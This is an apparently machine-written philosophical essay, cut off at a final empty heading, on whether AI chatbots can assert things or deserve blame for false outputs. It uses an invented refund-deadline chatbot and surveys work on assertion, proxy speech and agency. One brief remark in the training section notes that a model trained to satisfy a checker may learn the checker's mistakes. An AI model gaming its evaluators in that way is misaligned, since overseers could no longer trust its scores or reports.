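# Moral responsibility of AI systems for false outputs delivered to large user populations

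## How one AI system misinforms many people, and what "responsible" means

A false output is an answer from an AI system that says or implies something untrue, whatever the cause. Philosophers disagree about whether the system itself could ever be blameworthy for such an answer, meaning that it deserves blame and has not merely caused harm. They also disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the people who build, sell and use the system. Scale complicates both disputes, because one system can give many people the same false answer before anyone notices.

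In an invented example, a travel company runs a customer-service chatbot built on a language model it rents from another firm. A million customers ask the chatbot how long they have to claim a refund. The company's rule is 30 days, but the chatbot tells 100,000 of them that they have 60. Most of those 100,000 come to no harm, because they claim within 30 days or never claim. But 2,000 rely on the answer, claim too late and lose $200 each, or $400,000 in total. The loss averages 40 cents per customer who asked, or $4 per customer who got the wrong figure, although each customer actually loses either $200 or nothing.

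The developer is the firm that trained the model and decides how it behaves. The deployer is the travel company, which offers the model to the public in a product. The users are the customers, who ask the system questions and may act on the answers. One organisation can be both developer and deployer, as when an AI company runs its own chatbot, but here they are separate. We assume, as seems likely, that the developer has never read the refund policy and that the travel company knows nothing about how the model works internally.

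A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its developer adjusts the function's settings against enormous amounts of text until it predicts well which fragment of text comes next. In the more general terms of Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, such models learn the structure of their data and then produce new samples that resemble it. To answer the refund question, the model takes in the customer's words, along with any instructions and documents the travel company has supplied, and computes a probability for each possible next fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves chance. If the model gives "30" a probability of 0.9 and "60" a probability of 0.1, identical questions will draw the wrong figure about one time in ten. Wording matters too, since a customer who mentions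 a cruise, or writes in Portuguese, supplies a different text and so shifts the probabilities. Developers train their models further to answer accurately, which makes errors rarer without ruling them out. (One in ten is a convenient figure, not a measured rate.)

### Four uses of one word

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed that "responsible" has several meanings with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer discusses in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, although he always said the winter storms were responsible. A court found him responsible for negligence, and he is morally responsible for the deaths.

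The same analysis applies to the refund example. The chatbot's wrong answer was responsible for the late claims. The travel company was responsible for giving its customers the correct deadline. If a manager there read the first complaints and left the chatbot running because it saved money, she is responsible for the losses that followed. A court might hold the company responsible for the whole $400,000.

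The sentence about the wrong answer is only about causes. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to AI and borrows a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The wrong answer meets this test, but so do the 30-day rule and the customer's decision to wait. Many things can be causally responsible in this sense, including Hart's storms. The paper cites NHS England guidance that advises investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether because of its association with blame. It holds that causing a harm is necessary for blame and for legal liability, but not sufficient for either.

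The company's responsibility for giving the correct deadline is a duty attached to a role. Porter and colleagues distinguish such duties from tasks. The chatbot had the task of answering refund questions, as a dishwasher has the task of washing dishes, but the company still had the duty to answer them correctly.

In the manager's case, the claim assigns blame. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, imagines a guest who knocks over an expensive vase at a party. When the host angrily asks who is responsible, she wants to know whose fault it was, and a causal explanation will not satisfy her. A customer who has lost $200 is probably asking the same thing.

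Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to stop, and it can exist without moral fault. An employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence, and a manufacturer for a defective product, however careful they were. So the travel company might owe the $400,000 even if everyone on its staff behaved well. Conversely, the manager might deserve blame even if no court ever considers it.

Porter and colleagues exclude AI systems from blame and liability at the outset. No legal system treats them as persons, and on this view they are not moral agents (beings that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what they do) because they cannot choose to act otherwise. The legal claim is a fact about current law, but the framework assumes the moral claim rather than establishing it, and a growing number of philosophers reject it.

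### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Blame has several parts, and one of them is responsibility in the sense of attributability. An act is attributable to an agent when it shows something about the agent's character or concerns. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) describes two people who step on your foot. Abegail does it because somebody pushed her, and Babila does it because she wants to hurt you. The pain is the same, but Babila's act shows that she is cruel, whereas Abegail's shows nothing about her.

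Gary Watson's 1996 essay "Two Faces of Responsibility" argued that blame often also involves accountability, the sense of responsibility in which resentment, sanction or a demand for amends is fitting. Watson's test case, which Tognazzini retells, is a vicious criminal who had an abusive childhood. His cruelty expresses what he stands for, so it is attributable to him. Yet the thought that such a childhood would probably have ruined us too inclines us to pity him and to doubt that he deserves the full weight of resentment and punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry explains why conduct can be attributable to someone who isn't accountable for it. Holding people to account means making demands of them and treating them badly when they fall short, which has to be fair to them, whereas seeing that a man is cruel raises no question of fairness.

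In *Responsibility From the Margins* (2015), David Shoemaker set out a theory with a third sense of responsibility, answerability, which means that the agent can be asked to give its reasons. Talbert (2016), in a review also titled *Responsibility From the Margins*, explains that each sense in Shoemaker's theory has its own object and its own range of feelings. Attributability concerns character, and the fitting responses are admiration and disdain. Answerability concerns judgment, and the fitting responses are approval and disapproval. Accountability concerns regard for other people, and the fitting responses are gratitude and anger.

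The manager is responsible in all three senses. Leaving the chatbot on shows that she cared more about savings than about customers. Customers can ask her why she did not switch it off, and they can resent her for it and demand their money back. An ordinary adult who is responsible in one sense is usually responsible in the other two, which may be why everyday speech uses one word for all three.

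Shoemaker's evidence that the senses of responsibility are distinct comes from people to whom only some of them apply. A psychopath may be cruel, and disdain for his cruelty is fitting. But if he cannot see other people's interests as reasons, there is little sense in asking why he hurt someone instead of leaving them alone. And if he cannot feel what others feel, he cannot meet an angry demand that he appreciate what he has done. He is responsible only in the attributability sense. An adult with a mild intellectual disability may be poor at weighing reasons yet quite able to feel what she has done to someone, and Shoemaker counts her as accountable without being answerable. He therefore does not treat the senses as a series in which each requires the one before. Porter and colleagues roughly do, since they make attributability a precondition of accountability, but by attributability they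 mean voluntary authorship of an act, while Shoemaker means the expression of a character.

Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, rejects the division. Shoemaker had earlier defended it with the case of a serial killer's mother who judges her son worthless but cannot stop caring about him. He thought her care reflects on her, though it would be pointless to ask her to justify it. Smith replies that the mother does have reasons, which lie in her history with her son. A woman who gave the boy up for adoption at birth and never saw him again would presumably feel no such care. Smith concludes that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and that accountability is answerability where someone has broken an obligation to another person. Smith's point about the mother seems right, or at least as plausible as Shoemaker's reading, but it does not resolve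 the case of the psychopath as easily. Smith also admits to seeing no way to settle the disagreement over cases like the mother's by argument.

This disagreement affects whether machines can be responsible. Suppose someone showed that a chatbot's answers express something like a character, but that it makes no sense to ask the chatbot to justify them. The chatbot could then be responsible in one limited sense on Shoemaker's view, but it would not be responsible at all on Smith's.

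In a related dispute, Shoemaker ties accountability to a kind of anger through which we demand acknowledgment, so only someone able to understand the demand can be accountable. Talbert doubts that all blaming anger works like this, because people stay angry with the dead, who will never acknowledge anything. This example supports blaming machines less than it seems to, because the dead could once have understood what they did.

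### Control and knowledge

Philosophers have traditionally held that an agent is to blame for an action only if she meets two conditions, which Tognazzini traces to Book III of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. She must have had control over the action, so nobody is to blame for a muscle spasm. She must also have had some knowledge of what she was doing, so blameless ignorance is an excuse.

One theory of control requires that the agent could have done otherwise, and Porter and colleagues exclude AI systems for a similar reason. Another, from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, requires that the process behind the action respond to reasons. A hypnotised man lacks this kind of control because he would do the same thing whatever reasons there were against it. Some philosophers don't make control a condition of responsibility. Several of those whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups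 as attributionists hold that people can be to blame for attitudes or omissions outside their control, provided these reflect what they care about or judge important.

In the refund example, the developer and the travel company each had only partial control over what the chatbot told customers. No person chose the figure that any particular customer received. The developer shaped the model's behaviour across all subjects at once. The travel company chose to offer customers the chatbot, and it could have programmed a fixed reply to refund questions.

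*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a standard case for the knowledge condition. John presses a button on the wall of a gym, believing it is a light switch. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John's ignorance seems to excuse him unless he threw away the instruction booklet unread or missed a conspicuous warning sign above the button. Most philosophers think ignorance does not excuse someone who is to blame for being ignorant.

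They disagree about how much John needs to have foreseen. Some require him to have believed that Mary might break her arm, or something equally specific. Others require only that he believed someone might get hurt, and many ask only what he could reasonably have foreseen. The choice matters a lot for the travel company. Perhaps nobody there imagined that the chatbot would turn 30 days into 60, but anyone who gives a million customers access to a language model can foresee that some of them will get a wrong answer about something.

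These distinctions leave most of the moral questions in the example open. It is unclear whether the words "you have 60 days" are a statement when no person wrote them and, if they are, whether the travel company made it. What would the chatbot have to be like for blame to be fitting, and could a wrong figure ever show that it did not care about the truth? Did the company commit one wrong when it deployed the chatbot, or 100,000 wrongs, one for each customer who got the wrong answer? Someone may be at fault even if nobody at either firm foresaw the error, but it is unclear how to divide that fault between a developer who never read the refund policy, a deployer who perhaps never tested the answer, and customers who could have looked up the terms. Would blaming the chatbot achieve anything? Someone could repay the 2,000 customers who lost $200, but what does anyone owe the other 98,000, who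 lost nothing by the wrong answer and mostly do not know it was wrong?

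## Whether a chatbot's false answer is a statement, and whose

Suppose a clerk at the travel company had told a customer that she had 60 days to claim her refund. He would have made an assertion, a speech act that presents something as true and commits the speaker to it. She could ask what he had based it on, and if he had guessed, he would owe her an apology. Now suppose nobody told her anything, and she missed the deadline because her watch showed the wrong date. The watch would owe her no explanation, and it could not have lied to her or been careless with the truth. A watch is not responsible for its errors, although its maker might be.

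So it matters whether a chatbot is more like the clerk or the watch. If "you have 60 days" was a statement, somebody made it, and the customer can ask them to account for it. If it wasn't, the company may still be at fault for supplying a bad instrument, but nobody told her anything false.

Marsili, in *The definition of assertion*, describes as influential the view that asserting something involves a commitment to its truth. According to Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, this commitment means that in ordinary conversation we expect adults who assert something to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain why they think it true, not contradict it a moment later, and take it back if it turns out to have no support.

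### The view that nobody has spoken

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, hold that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have descriptive functions and the agents it deals with can sanction it. Outputs have descriptive functions, roughly, if their purpose is to be true or informative. A model trained only to predict text fails this requirement because the function of its outputs is at most to be likely continuations. Further training for accuracy may give its outputs the function of being true. The travel company's chatbot has presumably had such training, so whether it can make assertions depends on whether the agents it deals with can sanction it.

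Williams and Bayne break the sanction requirement into three conditions. Listeners must keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. People can keep track of a chatbot's mistakes, and developers train models on human ratings of their answers, which arguably makes the models sensitive to this tracking. But Butlin and Viebahn think losing credibility cannot be bad for a system that has no interests. A system would probably have to be conscious or care about something to have interests, and they see little reason to think that any current system meets either condition.

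They defend the last condition with an imaginary thermometer that has a feedback button. People press the button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its errors and it responds to their tracking, but it seems wrong to say that it asserts the temperature or that pressing the button punishes it.

Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer lacks more than interests. It can't defend or explain a reading, it doesn't switch between stating and joking, and it has no grasp of what temperature is. They suggest that if we imagine adding these abilities one by one, it becomes less obvious that the thermometer asserts nothing. They also point out that toddlers do something very like stating facts, although losing credibility isn't bad for them in any robust sense.

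A further problem with the condition is that a man who doesn't care what anyone thinks of him, and has nothing to lose by being caught, can still lie. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he has other interests, even if his credibility isn't one of them. But then the condition requires only that some things be bad for the speaker, and it is unclear why stating a refund deadline should require even that.

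Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They start from the widespread view that machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do. Their own reasons for holding it concern remorse and punishment, but the argument would work with any reasons. They then take from the philosopher Robert Brandom the claim that asserting is an act for which the speaker is responsible. If you say that something is made wholly of copper, you commit yourself to its conducting electricity and to its not being aluminium, and you have to defend these claims if someone objects. You also commit yourself to acting accordingly. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but who cannot really mean it because the child isn't about to grab a favourite toy and run.

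If asserting something requires being able to answer for it, and machines cannot answer for what they do, then machines cannot assert anything. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's outputs give us no reason to believe or do anything until a human vouches for them. They call this the testimony gap, after the "responsibility gap" that some philosophers see when a machine does harm and nobody is to blame.

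Sparrow and Flenady think we overlook the testimony gap because someone has nearly always vouched for the machine already. We believe we are trusting a pressure gauge, for example, when we are really trusting the engineer who installed it. The person who vouches for a machine can't pass on to it her duty to justify what she claims. If someone challenges her, "the machine said so" may excuse her for being wrong, but it does not justify her claim. This makes vouching for a chatbot a heavy burden, since no one can check everything it produces. Sparrow and Flenady worry that we will unjustly hold people to claims they never made and could not have stood behind.

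Sparrow and Flenady's conclusion about reasons for belief looks too strong when the machine is known to be reliable. Suppose a walker finds a thermometer with no maker's name on it. She tests it in melting ice and boiling water, then compares it with her own thermometer every day for a year, and it is never more than half a degree out. If it reads minus five one morning, she has an excellent reason to think it is freezing outside, though nobody has vouched for the thermometer. Sparrow and Flenady might reply that she now vouches for it herself, as they allow that a person can observe a machine over time, form beliefs from its outputs and be responsible for those beliefs. But she is entitled to vouch for it only because its record has already given her a reason to believe it.

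Brandom concedes much of this. He describes a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red, and he accepts that we can infer from the squawk that something red is there, because the two reliably go together. But the parrot isn't making a claim that we could adopt as a premise and hold it to. That seems right, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one Sparrow and Flenady draw. A reliable machine's output is evidence, as smoke is evidence of fire, even if nobody is asserting it.

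*AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman 2024) discusses the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker's view of automated announcements at railway stations. Fricker calls them "fake testimony", but she thinks that a passenger who finds out the voice is automated still has as good a reason to believe it as before. The refund chatbot gave the right figure to nine customers in ten, so a customer was not foolish to believe it, even if nobody had vouched for the figure.

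Arguments that chatbots cannot make assertions may weaken as the systems improve if they rely on what the systems cannot do. Sparrow and Flenady's example of something ChatGPT cannot do, stopping when a traffic light turns red, has aged badly now that AI drives cars. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, offers a version of the argument that better models can't refute. On this account, an asserter holds a position in a social practice, is open to challenge and sanction, and bears the consequences when others stop accepting what they say. No test of ability can show that a system holds such a position, so accountability stays with humans however capable the model is. But if people confer the position on one another, they could perhaps come to confer it on machines. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might do so, and the argument doesn't rule it out.

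### A company that speaks through a machine

Nickel's *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013) discusses an earlier kind of program that turned data into sentences, such as one that gave drivers directions and another that gave doctors a morning report on an infant in intensive care. Nickel called such a program a "speech actant", meaning an original source of a message, whether or not it is human. A medicine-cabinet thermometer doesn't qualify, even if it spells out its reading, because it draws no inferences and combines no information. The driving program does both and words the result to suit the listener, so it composes the message to a substantial degree.

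However, one party can compose a message while another is responsible for it. Nickel held that responsibility for artificial speech lies with persons or companies, "or with nobody at all". According to Williams and Bayne, the model for this is a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for a bag of flour. The request is his even though she does the talking. A claim that a person or company makes in this way through a machine is a proxy assertion.

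The proxy view can explain how a machine's answer might be dishonest even though the machine intends nothing. Nickel imagines that a coffee retailer pays the engineers of a navigation system to misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass its shops. The system's function is to state the fastest route and someone has deliberately designed it not to, so its directions are insincere. By the same test, if the travel company had set up its chatbot to say "60 days" in the hope that customers would claim too late, the company would have been lying to them. Nobody did that in the refund example, so on this view the company told 100,000 people something false but did not lie to them.

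Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, also treat artificial speakers as proxies, acting on behalf of the engineers who designed them. Applied literally to the refund example, this would mean that the developer's engineers told customers about a policy they had never read, which is hard to believe. Another of Green and Michel's cases fits better. A police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses whatever the system sends out, so the department is the natural candidate for the speaker. The travel company is in much the same position, because the refund policy is its own and it invited the public to ask about that policy in a chat window on its service.

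The proxy view is hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots. A chatbot may answer a question about medieval Bulgaria on which nobody at the AI company has an opinion. Williams and Bayne object that such conversations have no clear principal, no one whose assertion the machine could be delivering. They add a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. When a person reads out someone else's script, the assertion belongs entirely to whoever stands behind the script. A spokesman who chooses his own words makes his own assertions about what his employer thinks, so he needs the mental capacities that any speaker needs, and people can sanction him if he gets it wrong. A chatbot seems to fit neither case, because no person wrote its words in advance, and calling it a spokesman assumes that it can itself make assertions.

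In the case of the refund chatbot, at least, the company seems able to commit itself in advance to answers that nobody there has read, just as a man who hands a friend a signed blank cheque commits himself to a figure he hasn't seen. How far the company commits itself depends on what it tells people. A notice above the chat window warning that answers may be wrong and that the written terms prevail would presumably weaken the commitment, but a company that gives this warning and still steers every enquiry to the chatbot is trying to make people rely on the answers while avoiding responsibility for them.

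### Statements in a game of make-believe

Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) argues that nearly every major theory of meaning implies that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless. Some theories trace meaning to the speaker's intentions, which chatbots seem to lack. Others trace it to conventions that speakers choose to follow, or to causal links between words and things. Yet people plainly learn facts from chatbots. Mallory thinks the millions of people who use them are more likely to be pretending that the outputs have meaning than to be deluded.

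The account borrows Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, in which a prop is an object that determines what the players are to imagine. If an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience is to imagine a dagger, regardless of what the banana's grower intended. Similarly, the text on the screen is a prop that makes it true within the game that a character has said something.

Some games of make-believe help us learn facts. If someone tells you that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you picture a boot to locate a real place. Mallory thinks we use chatbots and pocket calculators in the same way. We talk as though a calculator answers our questions. Nobody believes this literally, but we still learn the result.

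Mallory uses the idea to reinterpret a well-known story about ELIZA, a simple program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to parody a psychotherapist. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, began typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of how easily normal people fall into delusion. Mallory instead compares her to a theatregoer who cries when a character dies, and finds it unsurprising that she didn't want a colleague watching while she typed about personal matters.

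Williams and Bayne object that this treats chatbots as no different from calculators, except that they make more convincing props. Mallory largely accepts the comparison. A different objection matters more for blame. The customer who waits until day 45 believes, rather than imagines, that she has 60 days, and she loses $200 as a result. Mallory could reply that she has carried the belief out of the game and into real life, as a traveller does with the location of Crotone. That may be a fair description of customers who know what a language model is. But some of the others probably thought the company was telling them its policy, and a few may have thought a person was typing. Mallory concedes that some users are mistaken about what they are talking to, and those users are not playing a game.

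### Chatbots that come close to asserting

Williams and Bayne think there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether chatbots assert things. A child who manages a few unsteady steps isn't quite a walker, and it would be odd to insist that she becomes one at an exact moment. Similarly, a toddler who says "zoo!" when asked what she did today is doing something close to stating a fact, although she has a limited grasp of words and of what her listener knows. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion. A proto-assertor has only some of the features of a full assertor, or has them only in part.

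They argue that chatbots fit this description. Chatbots can often defend, explain and withdraw their answers. We also worry about falsehoods in a chatbot's answers but not in a story we asked it to write, which suggests that only some of its outputs present things as facts. A chatbot may partly understand words for things it has never encountered, just as a blind person can partly grasp "red" by knowing how it relates to other words.

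Williams and Bayne also cite some evidence about belief, from an experiment by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark on two LLaMA models. Marks and Tegmark found patterns in the models' internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. A state that tracks truth and also affects the model's later output is at least somewhat like a belief. The evidence that models could reason about other people's minds was weaker in 2024, but Williams and Bayne doubt that proto-assertion needs much of that ability, since children under three arguably lack it too.

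Green and Michel reject partial speech acts because asserting and promising are "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". That seems too quick, given how gradually children learn to do both. But it is hard to see what a partial assertion commits anyone to. If a toddler misreports a trip to a farm, nobody thinks she owes her father an apology, while an older child who made the same mistake would get a mild correction. Perhaps a proto-assertor has a small share of an ordinary speaker's responsibility, or perhaps it has none until it is a full speaker. The concept of proto-assertion doesn't settle this question, which matters to a customer who has lost $200.

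Miller (2023), in *Holding Large Language Models to Account*, argues more directly that a chatbot can be responsible for its errors. The paper opposes a rule against naming AI systems as authors of scientific papers. The journal *Nature* and two bodies of editors and publishers had defended the rule by saying that such systems cannot take responsibility for the work. Drawing on Wittgenstein, Miller replies that using language means following rules, and that a being that follows rules must be able to get them systematically wrong. Most of what language models produce follows the rules of meaning, but some of it is patently false. Miller denies that a programmer's bug explains these falsehoods, since they come from settings that the model acquired in training.

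Miller then looks for a meaning of "taking responsibility" that every human author can satisfy, and settles on the possibility of learning from mistakes. Being open to punishment doesn't qualify, because journals publish work by authors who have died, and research misconduct often goes unpunished anyway. A language model can learn from mistakes because its developer can train it further on any errors the developer detects. The argument shows only that models can be responsible if they are genuine users of language, which Miller regards as an open question.

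But the self-correcting thermometer can also be systematically wrong, say by two degrees every time, and it too improves when people report its errors. Miller would rightly say that it isn't a user of language. In that case, however, its capacity for correction doesn't make it responsible, and it is unclear why the same capacity should matter so much for a chatbot. The standard may be good enough for a journal, whose main aim is to improve the scientific record. In the refund example, though, learning from the mistake gives the next customer the right deadline but provides neither reasons nor amends to the customer who has already lost her money.

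### The assistant that is still learning

Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that none of the usual candidates can answer for much of what chatbots tell us. He starts from the idea that when we speak, we make commitments to particular people. Someone who tells a friend that the bank opens on Sundays owes that friend a true answer with some basis, and normally owes nothing of the kind to everybody else in town. So a false statement gives the person addressed a complaint against whoever made it. When a chatbot made the statement, and neither the chatbot nor anyone else is a fitting target for the complaint, Löhr calls the result a speech act responsibility gap.

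Löhr's main example is "Alexa 2.0", an imaginary household assistant from Amazon. The manual warns buyers that it is a learning system and may need a year to adapt to them. If the owner orders chocolate through it and gets socks, her complaint is against Amazon, and Löhr agrees that the assistant was only a proxy. But suppose it tells her that the sun is shining when it isn't, or she asks it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon can reply that the device is working properly and still learning, as the manual said. Its engineers did not control what the assistant told her, and they can't find out exactly why it failed. Löhr concludes that Amazon isn't responsible for these failures, and would become responsible only if they continued after the assistant should have learned to avoid them.

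This leads Löhr to a dilemma. Either we broaden our notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots, or we accept that they don't speak at all, which he thinks would leave us with no language for what they do. He prefers to broaden the notion. But the alternative is less mysterious than he suggests. People say that the clock says noon without supposing that it has committed itself to anything, and Mallory's theory is one attempt to explain how such talk can be useful without being literally true.

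The argument probably does not carry over to the refund chatbot. Alexa 2.0 keeps changing in each owner's home, as it is meant to, and Amazon cannot do the learning for it. The refund chatbot is presumably the same model for every customer until the developer retrains it, which the developer can do at will. The travel company can't retrain it, but it can give the chatbot the correct policy, bar it from discussing refunds or switch it off. Löhr himself says that a company is responsible for its chatbot's racist remarks, partly because it is in control of fixing the problem. The travel company should likewise be responsible for its chatbot's answer of "60 days", at least once it learns of the error.

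Before then, Löhr could still say, correctly, that nobody could predict which customers would get the wrong figure. But the company didn't need to predict that. The chatbot gave the wrong figure one time in ten. If someone at the company had asked it the question 50 times, and the answers had been independent, the chance of seeing no errors would have been 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

Löhr's example also depends heavily on the manual. Amazon escapes blame because it told buyers to expect a year of mistakes and they bought the device on those terms, not because of anything about machine speech. The travel company's customers never agreed to help train anything.

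His argument is stronger for chatbots that adapt to each user, as he says the companion app Replika already does. A developer that can retrain the underlying model at any time may still not know what a particular user has taught her companion over a year of conversation. The point about directed complaints holds even where a company is plainly responsible. A customer misled by a clerk could get an apology from both the clerk and his employer, but a customer misled by a chatbot can get one only from the company. That loss is probably small when the error concerns a refund deadline, but it may be larger for somebody who has confided in the same chatbot every evening.

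### Who told the customer she had 60 days?

If Butlin and Viebahn are right, a travel company's chatbot that gives a customer the wrong deadline has not asserted anything. Its words were misleading evidence of the deadline, and if that is all that happened, the customer can complain only of a faulty instrument, like a slow station clock. But Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use AI systems to make proxy assertions, so they could still hold that the company asserted the false deadline through the chatbot. Sparrow and Flenady could also treat the company as the speaker, if deploying the chatbot to a million customers counts as vouching for it. Fenoglio would in any case look for an accountable party only among the humans.

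On Nickel's view, the travel company told her that she had 60 days. It also told 900,000 other people that they had 30, so it contradicted itself without noticing. It owes her its reasons for saying 60 but has none.

On Mallory's view, a fictional assistant told her the date inside a game. Outside the game, the company supplied a prop that people would use to find a real date, so the company is like a publisher whose map puts Crotone in the wrong place. Williams and Bayne would say that the chatbot came close to telling her. She could ask it to explain itself or take the answer back, and it might do both convincingly, but she would still have to go to the company for her $200. Miller would add that, if the chatbot really uses language, it made the mistake and is responsible for it, in the limited sense that training could improve the chatbot. If we broadened responsibility as Löhr recommends,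 she could hold the chatbot to what it told her, although it is hard to say what she would gain.

The proxy view seems to fit this example best, because the company sets the deadline and offered the chatbot as a place to ask about it. The view would fit much less well if the customer had asked a general-purpose chatbot on the developer's own website the same question. The developer has no say over the travel company's refunds and has never claimed to know the policy, so it would be hard to treat "60 days" as the developer's statement. The customer would be closer to someone who had read an inaccurate thermometer.

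## What kind of agency blame requires

The refund chatbot would deserve blame for telling customers they had 60 days only if it were a moral agent, and philosophers disagree about what moral agency requires. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that no language model of the present kind qualifies, including models that handle images and sound and reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. On this view, responsibility for what the systems produce lies with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them.

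### Keshet's four premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency: the agent's actions express commitments that it can justify or disown.
2. An agent can bear commitments only if it has intrinsic intentionality and is capable of self-attributed action.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity for self-attributed action, so they lack this free will.

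Keshet concludes that language models are not fit subjects of moral responsibility, although we can still judge their outputs correct or incorrect.

"Intentionality" here means aboutness and has little to do with doing things on purpose. If a woman looks into a yard and thinks, "There is a dog in the yard," her thought is about a dog and means something to her whether or not anyone else interprets it. If there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning, not mistaken. Keshet calls the woman's kind of aboutness intrinsic and the thermometer's derived, and he says language models have only the derived kind. Self-attributed action means recognising what one does as one's own, as a person does when she admits she broke a promise.

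Keshet supports the first premise by contrasting someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Most wrong answers that people give at work fall between the two. A clerk who gets the refund deadline wrong because he was too lazy to check has not committed himself to deceiving anyone, but we blame him anyway. This example does not refute the premise if the premise is about what kind of being can be blamed, since the clerk is able to make commitments. Philosophers who base blame on what an agent wants, or fails to want, may still reject it.

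The second premise depends on what makes a thought meaningful "for" its subject. If the subject must be conscious of the meaning, Keshet has restated a consciousness requirement and needs to argue for it. If the state must only affect what the system does, whether or not anyone interprets it, some models may pass. The truth-tracking patterns that Marks and Tegmark found in two LLaMA models were presumably shaping the models' answers before anyone examined them. Keshet stays neutral on what intrinsic intentionality ultimately consists in, so it is hard to tell which of these tests he thinks the models fail.

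The third premise adds little, because the conclusion follows from the other three. It does help Keshet against anyone who thinks that randomness gives a model free will. He is right that when the software draws "60" with a probability of 0.1, the draw is no more a choice than the roll of a die. But the software could instead pick the most probable fragment every time. Nothing would then be random, and we would still not know whether the model was responsible.

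What changes the probabilities seems more important. If the travel company adds its refund policy to the text and the chance of "60" falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the answer is still drawn at random, but the probabilities have changed in response to the best reason for saying 30.

In an appendix, Keshet replies to several objections. One appeals to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires because this helps us predict it. Keshet answers that the practice reflects how we model the system's behaviour and leaves open whether its supposed beliefs mean anything to it. Another objection comes from functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, regardless of what it is made of. Keshet answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs would not show that a system's states were meaningful for it. But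 functionalists also care about what happens between input and output, and many would say that a state's meaning for the system consists entirely in its playing the right role there, which Keshet's reply assumes is false.

Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even if it has causes, as long as the process behind it responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this but argues that language models follow statistical correlations and do not recognise reasons as reasons. This is at least partly a claim about how models behave, so evidence can count for or against it.

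### What training adds

The fourth premise rests partly on how developers train models. According to Keshet, a model learns to predict each fragment of human text from the real text before it, rather than from its own earlier guesses. He says that sampling plays no part in training, and that the training objective reflects regularities in how people use words, not whether what they say is true.

This accurately describes the first stage of training but leaves out reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily in later stages. The model generates its own answers, a person, another model or an automatic checker scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Suppose the developer trained the refund chatbot this way, scoring "30" as 1 and "60" as 0. At the start, nine answers in ten are right, so the average score is 0.9. In a simple version of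 the method, each "30" scores 0.1 above the average and becomes slightly more likely, while each "60" scores 0.9 below it and has its probability reduced by a larger step. After enough rounds, the chatbot rarely gives the wrong figure.

So sampling is part of training, and the objective can depend on truth wherever somebody can check the answer. The omission matters because Keshet means his argument to cover reasoning models, which developers train largely in this way. Training with rewards doesn't show that the models are moral agents, since people train pigeons with rewards too. A model that learns to satisfy a checker may also learn the checker's mistakes. But Keshet can't rule out a grasp of truth by arguing that nothing in training depends on it.

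One of his other reasons is the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad formulated in 1990. If a system knows words only through their relations to other words, it is hard to see how they could come to mean anything to it. Keshet thinks that models with access to images and sound only partly escape this problem, because they still rely mostly on text. The problem looks more serious for "dog" than for "refund deadline", because people create deadlines with words and the clerk learned about this one by reading.

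Keshet also argues that a model has no unified point of view from which to own or disown an answer. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, likewise hold that chatbots lack a unified self, though they think neural networks could in principle learn models of themselves and use them for something like self-assessment. The refund chatbot holds a million separate conversations and, unless the company has given it a memory, carries nothing from one to another. A customer who comes back on day 61 to complain finds the same model, but it has no record of having told her anything. This lack of memory supports Keshet's conclusion better than the point about sampling does, although it depends on how companies build their products.

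### Acting and having moral concepts

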